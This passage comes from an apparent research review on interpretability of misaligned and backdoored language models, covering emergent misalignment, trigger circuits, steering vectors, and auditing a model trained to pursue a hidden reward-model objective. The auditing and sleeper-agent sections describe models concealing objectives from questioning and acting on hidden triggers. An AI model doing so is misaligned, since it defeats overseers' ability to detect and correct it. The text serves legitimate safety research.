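|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable, since copying their outputs from one fine-tuned model to another recovered 59% to 119% of their effect on the preference for misaligned answers, though the test used only nine prompts. These heads therefore help carry the misaligned content, but the test included no cue, so the results do not show whether they belong to a gate.

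Removing this content during training is harder, because the model can learn to represent it another way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two earlier penalties that failed, one because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. The paper reports that completely projecting out a persona direction worked better, and that misalignment did not return in a second pass through the data.

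Misaligned models may not all have the same internal signature, though. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor features of the data, and that current analyses provide limited evidence of stable signatures. In its experiments, differences in answer length explained much of why a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately.

### Adapters that read and write

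Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters, which leave a model's original weights frozen and add a small trainable change. In the simplest kind, a rank-one adapter, a layer with weights W and input h produces

Wh + b(a · h)

where a and b are vectors learned in training. The dot product a · h measures how strongly the input matches a, and b is the change that the adapter writes. A rank-one adapter could therefore combine a gate and its content, with a reading the context and b producing the behaviour.

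For example, suppose the first coordinate of h is 1 in coding contexts and 0 elsewhere, and the second is always 1. The adapter adds b only in coding contexts if a = (1, 0), but everywhere if a = (0, 1). The same b could therefore cause either conditional or unconditional misalignment, depending on a.

Edward Turner and colleagues reduced their study of emergent misalignment to a rank-one adapter on one weight matrix, whose two vectors are easy to inspect. But an adapter that could work as a gate may not do so. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained rank-64 adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B. When an adapter was trained to make the model prefer risky or safe options, the vectors it added lay along almost the same line for a training example and for an unrelated passage about a naval battle. Adding one fixed vector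 at the last token worked about as well as the adapter, so the model did not need a new gate for this task.

More surprisingly, a fixed vector could also make the model's behaviour depend on a trigger. The researchers trained a vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Although they added the same vector to the last token every time, the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples like those in training.

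They suggest that the vector changes which tokens the last token attends to. Suppose the last token's query is (3, 0), an ordinary token's key is (1, 0) and the trigger's key is (0, 1). The trigger then receives about 5% of the attention. If the added vector changes the query to (3, 6), the trigger receives about 95%. In a prompt without the trigger, the ordinary token still receives all the attention. If the trigger's value favours the risky option, the vector makes the model choose that option only when the trigger is present.

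Restoring the original model's queries at the last token in every layer stopped the trigger from working, which supports this explanation. The gate seems to lie in the match between queries and keys, as it did in Traylor and colleagues' small transformer. The experiment did not identify which heads are responsible. The added vector is not itself conditional, so inspecting it alone would not reveal the gate.

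Findings from adapters may not apply to full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) finds that training an adapter on insecure code makes Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned and moves its activity towards the misalignment direction. Full fine-tuning on the same data does not cause broad misalignment and moves activity away from that direction.

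### When one context resembles another

A weight change can also act as a gate because it affects similar inputs in similar ways. In the rank-one example, an adapter with a = (1, 0) is activated by any input with a large first coordinate, whether or not that input is about code. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) propose in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that this is how harmless training can cause harm elsewhere.

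Four models were fine-tuned on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice to preserve and share research data. They were then asked about similar situations in which the same behaviour would be wrong, such as handling the private data of an app's users. Misaligned answers about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. In another experiment, models learned to select animals by sex for breeding, and misaligned answers about gender equality among people rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Results on general alignment tests mostly changed little.

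The team found a separate misalignment vector for each subject by comparing activity during misaligned and aligned answers. These vectors were nearly orthogonal, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment found cosine similarities above 0.8 between vectors from models trained on different data. Depending on the training, harmful behaviour can therefore have a separate vector for each subject or one that many subjects share.

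To find what activates this content, Bakman and colleagues measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activity at the end of the training questions. When they added the average shift to the original model's activity as it read the test questions, it gave misaligned answers more often than when they added a random vector. They also subtracted the average activity for the test questions from the model's activity on the training questions during fine-tuning. This made the two contexts less alike and reduced later misalignment in most cases, and the models still learned the training data.

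This is some of the best causal evidence about a context signal in a misaligned model. It is less clear evidence about the gate, because the researchers added the shift at every layer and every token of the question. The shift might already contain information about how to answer, so adding it could supply the content of the answer as well as the context signal.

### From trigger to output

Researchers can trace the path from cue to behaviour more easily when they know the exact trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, a three-word phrase that switches the output from English to French.

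The researchers replaced the phrase's representation with noise, patched in activity from runs where the phrase was intact, and measured how much of the switch each component restored.

1. In layers 3 to 7 of 32, attention heads combine information from the phrase at the last token. No head restored more than about 3% of the switch on its own, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%.
2. The signal then remains at the last token through the middle layers. Corrupting that token's state at any layer stops the switch, but also damages the model's other abilities.
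3. The feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into French output and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

A probe that recognises ordinary French did not detect the signal in many of the middle and late layers, even though it was still there. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal lies at right angles to the direction for French. However, they could not find a stable direction for French in those layers, so the patching results are stronger evidence. Those results show that a context signal can pass through many layers without resembling the behaviour it causes. The search located the signal and the main step that converts it into output, which is the closest any of these studies comes to tracing a complete gate.

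The output stage seems to use components the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of three sizes from the same family, with triggers for French and German. They ranked the attention heads that respond to a trigger and, separately, those that respond to ordinary text in the same language. Three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, far more than expected by chance. Removing the shared heads made the models much worse at predicting German text, with or without a trigger. For French, removing them made no significant difference in the two larger models, perhaps because those models had learned from so much French text.

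The trigger therefore has its own early signal but shares heads with ordinary language use. Deleting those heads to disable a trigger might also damage the model's normal use of the language. Switching languages is not a goal, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful triggers also use existing circuits.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. A linear probe could identify the inputs that would set it off, although the examples used to fit the probe contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The probe might detect the context signal or the content that signal selects. Because it scores one input at a time, it could flag a trigger when one appears but would not necessarily reveal a dormant goal beforehand.

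*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) looks for unusually strong interactions between features in a much smaller model. Features at the trigger and at the start of the malicious output interact more strongly than those at most other tokens. The method learns the features from text without the trigger, but it needs the trigger in the input to give a warning. It suggests where a gate might receive or send information but doesn't identify the gate.

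### Auditing a hidden objective

In practice, an auditor may know neither the cue nor the behaviour. Samuel Marks and colleagues created this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model learned 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in every recipe. Each kind of request in effect cued a different odd behaviour. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three found it.

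Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on documents that described all the supposed preferences, then rewarded it for acting on most of them. It also began to act more often on five preferences that they had left out of the reward stage. This is more consistent with a general objective that draws on what the model learned about reward models than with a collection of separate habits, because those five preferences had appeared only in the documents.

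After further training to hide its objective, the model almost never revealed it under automated questioning. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama contained a feature that was active when the model recommended films, encouraged people to vote or used unnecessary decimal places to score higher with a reward model. The feature was also active on the documents that had taught the model these preferences. It could be part of the content that connects the behaviours. However, it also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not test whether changing its activity would stop the behaviours. They did not find the gate or the context signals for the individual behaviours.

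*Diff Mining* (2026) searches for the objective by comparing the next-token predictions of the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text, without using activations. It lists the tokens whose predictions differ most. In the replication, it found words related to at least a third of the 52 preferences, including "chocolate", and the word "AI", which suggested their common theme. The method can reveal what the objective is about before an auditor knows the cue, but not where the network represents it. The search still depends on context, because different collections of text revealed different preferences.

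## What steering can and cannot show about modular goals

An auditor who finds a hidden objective will want to know whether they can remove it without damaging the rest of the model. Steering seems to offer a quick answer, through an argument with three steps:

1. Adding a vector to a network's activity changes which goal the network pursues.
2. The vector therefore represents that goal.
3. The goal is therefore a module, which an experimenter could remove or swap while everything else keeps working.

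Each step can fail even if the one before it holds.

### How reliably a vector changes behaviour

Steering experiments often report an average effect, which can hide inputs on which the vector does nothing or backfires. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs from 40 datasets, using chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which showed a particular trait. The researchers computed a steering vector from the average difference in activity between the two answers, added λ times this vector, and measured

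m(λ) = logit(trait answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the score that a model converts into a probability. They varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined steerability as the slope of the best straight line through the results. If m rises from −1 at λ = −1 to 3 at λ = 1, for example, the slope is 2.

The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets almost half were negative, meaning that the vector made the trait less likely on those inputs. An average can hide this. If the slope is +2 on 60% of inputs and −1 on the rest, the average is +0.8, which looks like a modest success.

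Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait. On some datasets the vector worked better when the trait answer was option A, and on others when it was option B, even though the researchers had balanced the options when computing it. They also tested the vectors after adding instructions to show more or less of the trait. Most vectors still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the original and modified prompts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards a goal it would not otherwise pursue.

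Researchers can now partly predict which steering vectors will fail. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the activity differences for individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

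SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activity for trait answers and other answers. If the activity is (3, 1) or (3, −1) for trait answers and (1, 1) or (1, −1) for other answers, then μ = (2, 0), each variance is 1, and the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If the second coordinate were 3 or −3 instead, μ would be the same, but each variance would be 9 and the ratio would fall to 4/18 ≈ 0.22.

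Across all the models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, and 0.74 after controlling for the dataset, so it does more than identify easy datasets. In artificial data with a known true direction, it closely tracked how well μ matched that direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). Vectors may therefore often fail because they are poor estimates of the direction the researcher wanted, although Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence is correlational. Processing after the intervention probably matters too. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

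A steering vector's failure is weak evidence that a network has no representation of a goal. If a vector succeeds, its effect still needs to be checked on individual inputs and in different contexts, since Gilg and colleagues' preference direction made the evil persona more evil but did not have that effect on the Assistant. These datasets also measure a preference between two answers, which is very different from pursuing a target through an unfamiliar maze.

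### Vectors that open an unused pathway

Even a vector that works on every input may not be the signal the network normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the problem with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The unit h₁ also varies with x but is not connected to the output. The unit h₂ is connected to the output but is always 0.

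Now suppose we patch activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched activity is therefore (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network would normally give for x = 5, even though h₃ is still 1. The patch has converted part of the difference in h₁, which normally has no effect on the output, into activity in h₂, which is normally inactive.

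Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model. When a sentence introduces two people and ends with one of them giving something to someone, the model completes it with the other person's name, so it should follow "Ann and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed a book to" with "Ann". It does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name was introduced first or second. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which Minder and colleagues built on, to find directions that reverse this signal when patched. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

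| Activity patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward layer converts 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity cannot affect its output. Most of the effect of this layer's direction depended on those dimensions. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test easily, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation of the signal.

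Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these results as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They argue that a genuine representation can have a disconnected part, because inputs also cause variation that later components ignore. In the three-unit network, even h₃ seems to fail the test. When Wu and colleagues keep only the part of the h₃ direction that affects the output, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5.

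That figure depends on a choice of scale, however, because Wu and colleagues leave the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to strengthen their case. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test does not distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden activity swaps the directions' roles.

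Wu and colleagues' criticisms of the language-model experiments are more convincing. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves the measured preference without changing any answers, and the feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because several components often contribute to one signal, so a partial effect can matter. In a factual-recall experiment, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that this training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer, and that the direction should also work on facts it was not trained on.

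The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. If replacing all of a layer's activity does not shift the answer as intended, but replacing one direction within it does, that direction is probably not how the network normally carries the signal. The layer could contain two signals that cancel each other, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common. The dispute matters little to someone who only wants to control the network, but it matters to someone looking for the network's own goal, because a direction that works by opening an unused pathway shows where a goal can be inserted, not where the network represents one.

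Interventions can also put the network in states it never normally reaches, as the uniform offsets probably did in the Heist agent. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measures this for patching with mean differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. With all three methods, the patched activity differed from natural activity more than natural samples differed from one another, even where the behaviour was highly accurate.

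### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose the later layers of a network respond only to the sum of two activations. Adding either (2, 0) or (0, 2) raises the sum by 2, although the vectors are at right angles, so measuring the output cannot show which one matches the network's own signal.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem for five traits in two language models. Adding perturbations at right angles to the vectors produced new vectors with equivalent effects on behaviour, and varying the prompts did not distinguish them. The paper concludes that steering works, but that its effects alone are not enough to establish what a vector represents. Similarly, in Braun's experiments, seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well.

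The vectors are still not arbitrary, because in the example both (2, 0) and (0, 2) contain (1, 1), the part that changes the sum. They differ only in a part that the later layers ignore. To find out which vector resembles the network's own signal, a researcher has to look at how activity changes when the context alone switches the goal.

### Single-neuron switches

A vector can be as simple as the output of one neuron. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a fixed direction v to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied what happens as this contribution grows. If r is the stream's normal state and t the dose, the new state is r + tv. A rescaling step comes before each later component, so the effect depends mainly on the direction of the new state. Liu measured how closely it aligns with v:

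cos θ = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

This formula assumes that v starts at right angles to r, which was nearly true for most neurons. The number g is the size of the added contribution relative to the stream. At g = 1, the two are equally large and cos θ is about 0.71.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B made the model multiply instead of add when it completed sums. The model still added below an alignment of about 0.3, switched sharply to multiplication above that, and its output collapsed near 0.84. The useful range of doses is therefore about g = 0.31 to 1.55. A dose of g = 0.5 gives an alignment of 0.45, inside the range, while g = 3 gives 0.95, well beyond it. An experimenter who tried only g = 3 might conclude that the neuron merely breaks the model. In Qwen3 4B, another neuron switched the output from English to Chinese on all 12 test prompts.

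The range varies in width between models. Liu tested 24 random neurons in each of several models. Output collapsed at an average g of 1.37 to 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models, but at only 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. A g of 0.31 corresponds to an alignment of about 0.30, so a neuron would have almost no room to switch the language or the operation before the output collapsed. Liu links this early collapse to Gemma's residual stream, whose size comes almost entirely from one dimension.

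Searches based on small changes can miss these switches, because a neuron that has little effect when changed slightly may still have a strong effect when changed more. The arithmetic neuron came last when Liu ranked 61 candidates by the immediate effect of a tiny change, and the language neuron was in the bottom few percent of a similar ranking.

The doses are still very large. When Llama starts to multiply, one neuron contributes almost a third as much as the entire residual stream. Liu found candidate neurons by comparing activity on contrasting prompts, so they have some natural connection with the behaviour, but dosing them does not show how much the model relies on them. Silencing the arithmetic neuron on ordinary multiplication problems would test this better. It is also unclear what the switch changes. The dose might make the model treat the plus sign as a multiplication sign, which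 would change its representation of the problem but not its aim of giving the right answer.

### Steering along a curve

A steering vector moves a network's activity in a straight line, but the network may arrange related states along a curve. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. When researchers asked the model questions such as what day comes five days after Sunday, its activity formed seven clusters, one for each day, arranged around a rough circle in the order of the week.

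Steering the model from Monday to Friday along the circle changed the most likely answer to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and finally Friday. Steering along a straight line sometimes made the model predict words that were not days. Geometry helps to explain this. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day.

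The researchers also worked in reverse, looking for changes in activity that would produce the natural sequence of answers, without using the circle they had found in the activity. The path of these changes closely followed that circle. This is better evidence about what the activity represents than a single successful push, because the intermediate states produce sensible intermediate answers. The researchers report similar structure for months, letters and ages, and in a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill.

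The location of a target could also have a curved representation. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, a nonlinear probe decoded the map far more accurately than a linear one, so steering in a straight line towards a new goal square might produce activity that corresponds to no square. Braun suspects that many steering vectors are unreliable because a single straight direction is too simple to approximate the behaviour's representation.

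### What a double dissociation adds

Showing that a goal is a module requires a double dissociation, in which removing one set of components impairs only goal A and removing another impairs only goal B. It also requires testing a skill that both goals need. A steering vector is not enough evidence, even if it perfectly matches the network's own goal signal.

The figures below are invented. They describe an agent that fetches object A in one context and object B in another, and the last column gives its success at reaching a neutral exit.

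| Components ablated | Fetches A | Fetches B | Navigates to exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Set A | 20% | 88% | 94% |
| Set B | 88% | 20% | 94% |

Both ablations are needed because damage to a general skill can hurt one goal more than the other. Suppose object A is usually farther away than B, so that fetching it takes more steps. Damage to a general skill, such as remembering which corridors are dead ends, might then cut success on A to 40% but on B only to 80%, even though A has no components of its own. Such damage could not also explain why removing set B ruins the easier goal and spares the harder one. The navigation column addresses another possibility, that each set contains the skills for reaching one kind of place. An agent that can still reach the exit still has its general ability to get around, although a stricter test would put the exit where A and B usually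 are.

Driscoll and colleagues found a double dissociation between groups of units that selected different kinds of evidence. Researchers have shown only half of one in the maze agent, since nobody has removed its attraction to the corner while sparing its attraction to cheese. Adding a vector cannot supply the missing half, because it shows that a network can pursue a goal more strongly but does not show what the network loses without the components that normally support that goal.

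### Hidden modules and steerable shared parts

Ablation can miss components too, when they are redundant. If the invented agent has two copies of the components for goal A, and either copy is enough, then ablating only one will not stop the agent from pursuing that goal.

| Components ablated | Fetches A | Fetches B |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 88% | 88% |
| Second copy | 88% | 88% |
| Both copies | 20% | 88% |

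Removing either copy alone causes a drop of 2 percentage points, so a search that ablates one component at a time would find nothing important. Removing both causes a drop of 70 points, 66 more than the sum of the separate effects. Goal A has its own components, but only a joint ablation reveals them. The compute needed to test every pair grows quickly with the number of components. A model with 448 attention heads, like GPT-J, has 100,128 pairs, and a goal might have three copies, which would require testing triples.

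The extra copy may be inactive at first. Makelov and colleagues cite work on large language models in which normally dormant components became active when researchers ablated another component. Redundancy might also explain why setting channel 55 to zero only slightly weakened the maze agent's pursuit of cheese, since ten other channels also track the cheese. Steering can help in these cases. If adding a direction redirects the agent but removing it has no effect, the researcher has reason to look for other components that carry the same signal.

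The opposite mistake is to treat a shared component as a module because it responds well to steering. Imagine that a single unit u sends the invented agent to A when u is positive and to B when u is negative. An experimenter can choose the goal every time by adding or subtracting a large enough number. But if they fix u at 0, nothing directs the agent toward either object, and its success on both goals falls. Both goals depend on u to select between them. The unit itself may be separable from the rest of the network, but controlling it does not show that either goal has its own components.

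In a real network, a single direction can be effective even when many parts contribute to it. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment in GPT-2, a single direction in the residual stream produced the predicted answer about 70% of the time. In the layer where this signal mainly emerges, a direction in any one attention head worked 0% of the time, and a direction across the two most important heads worked less than 20% of the time. The signal emerged clearly only when they considered many heads together.

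Whether this signal counts as modular depends on what the experimenter removes. No single head contains it, so it can't be removed by cutting out one head. The direction in the residual stream might still be separable. Testing this would require removing only that direction and checking whether the model can still do other tasks. A successful swap along the direction doesn't show that it is separable, because the same direction may also carry information that those tasks need.

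### What Anthropic expects from interpretability

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully decompose a network into components and describe how they interact, which could settle such questions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One priority is to monitor a model's internal activity for misaligned behaviour that does not appear in its written reasoning. Lindsey describes this as increasingly urgent because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Another priority is to investigate misbehaviour after it happens, including which features of the context drove the model's decisions. This resembles the search for a context signal, except that the investigators already know a context in which the behaviour appeared.

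Monitoring also requires weaker evidence than inferring from steering that goals are modular. A signal that reliably rises before a model misbehaves is useful even if it only correlates with the goal and removing it would not change the model's behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but according to Lindsey, the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.
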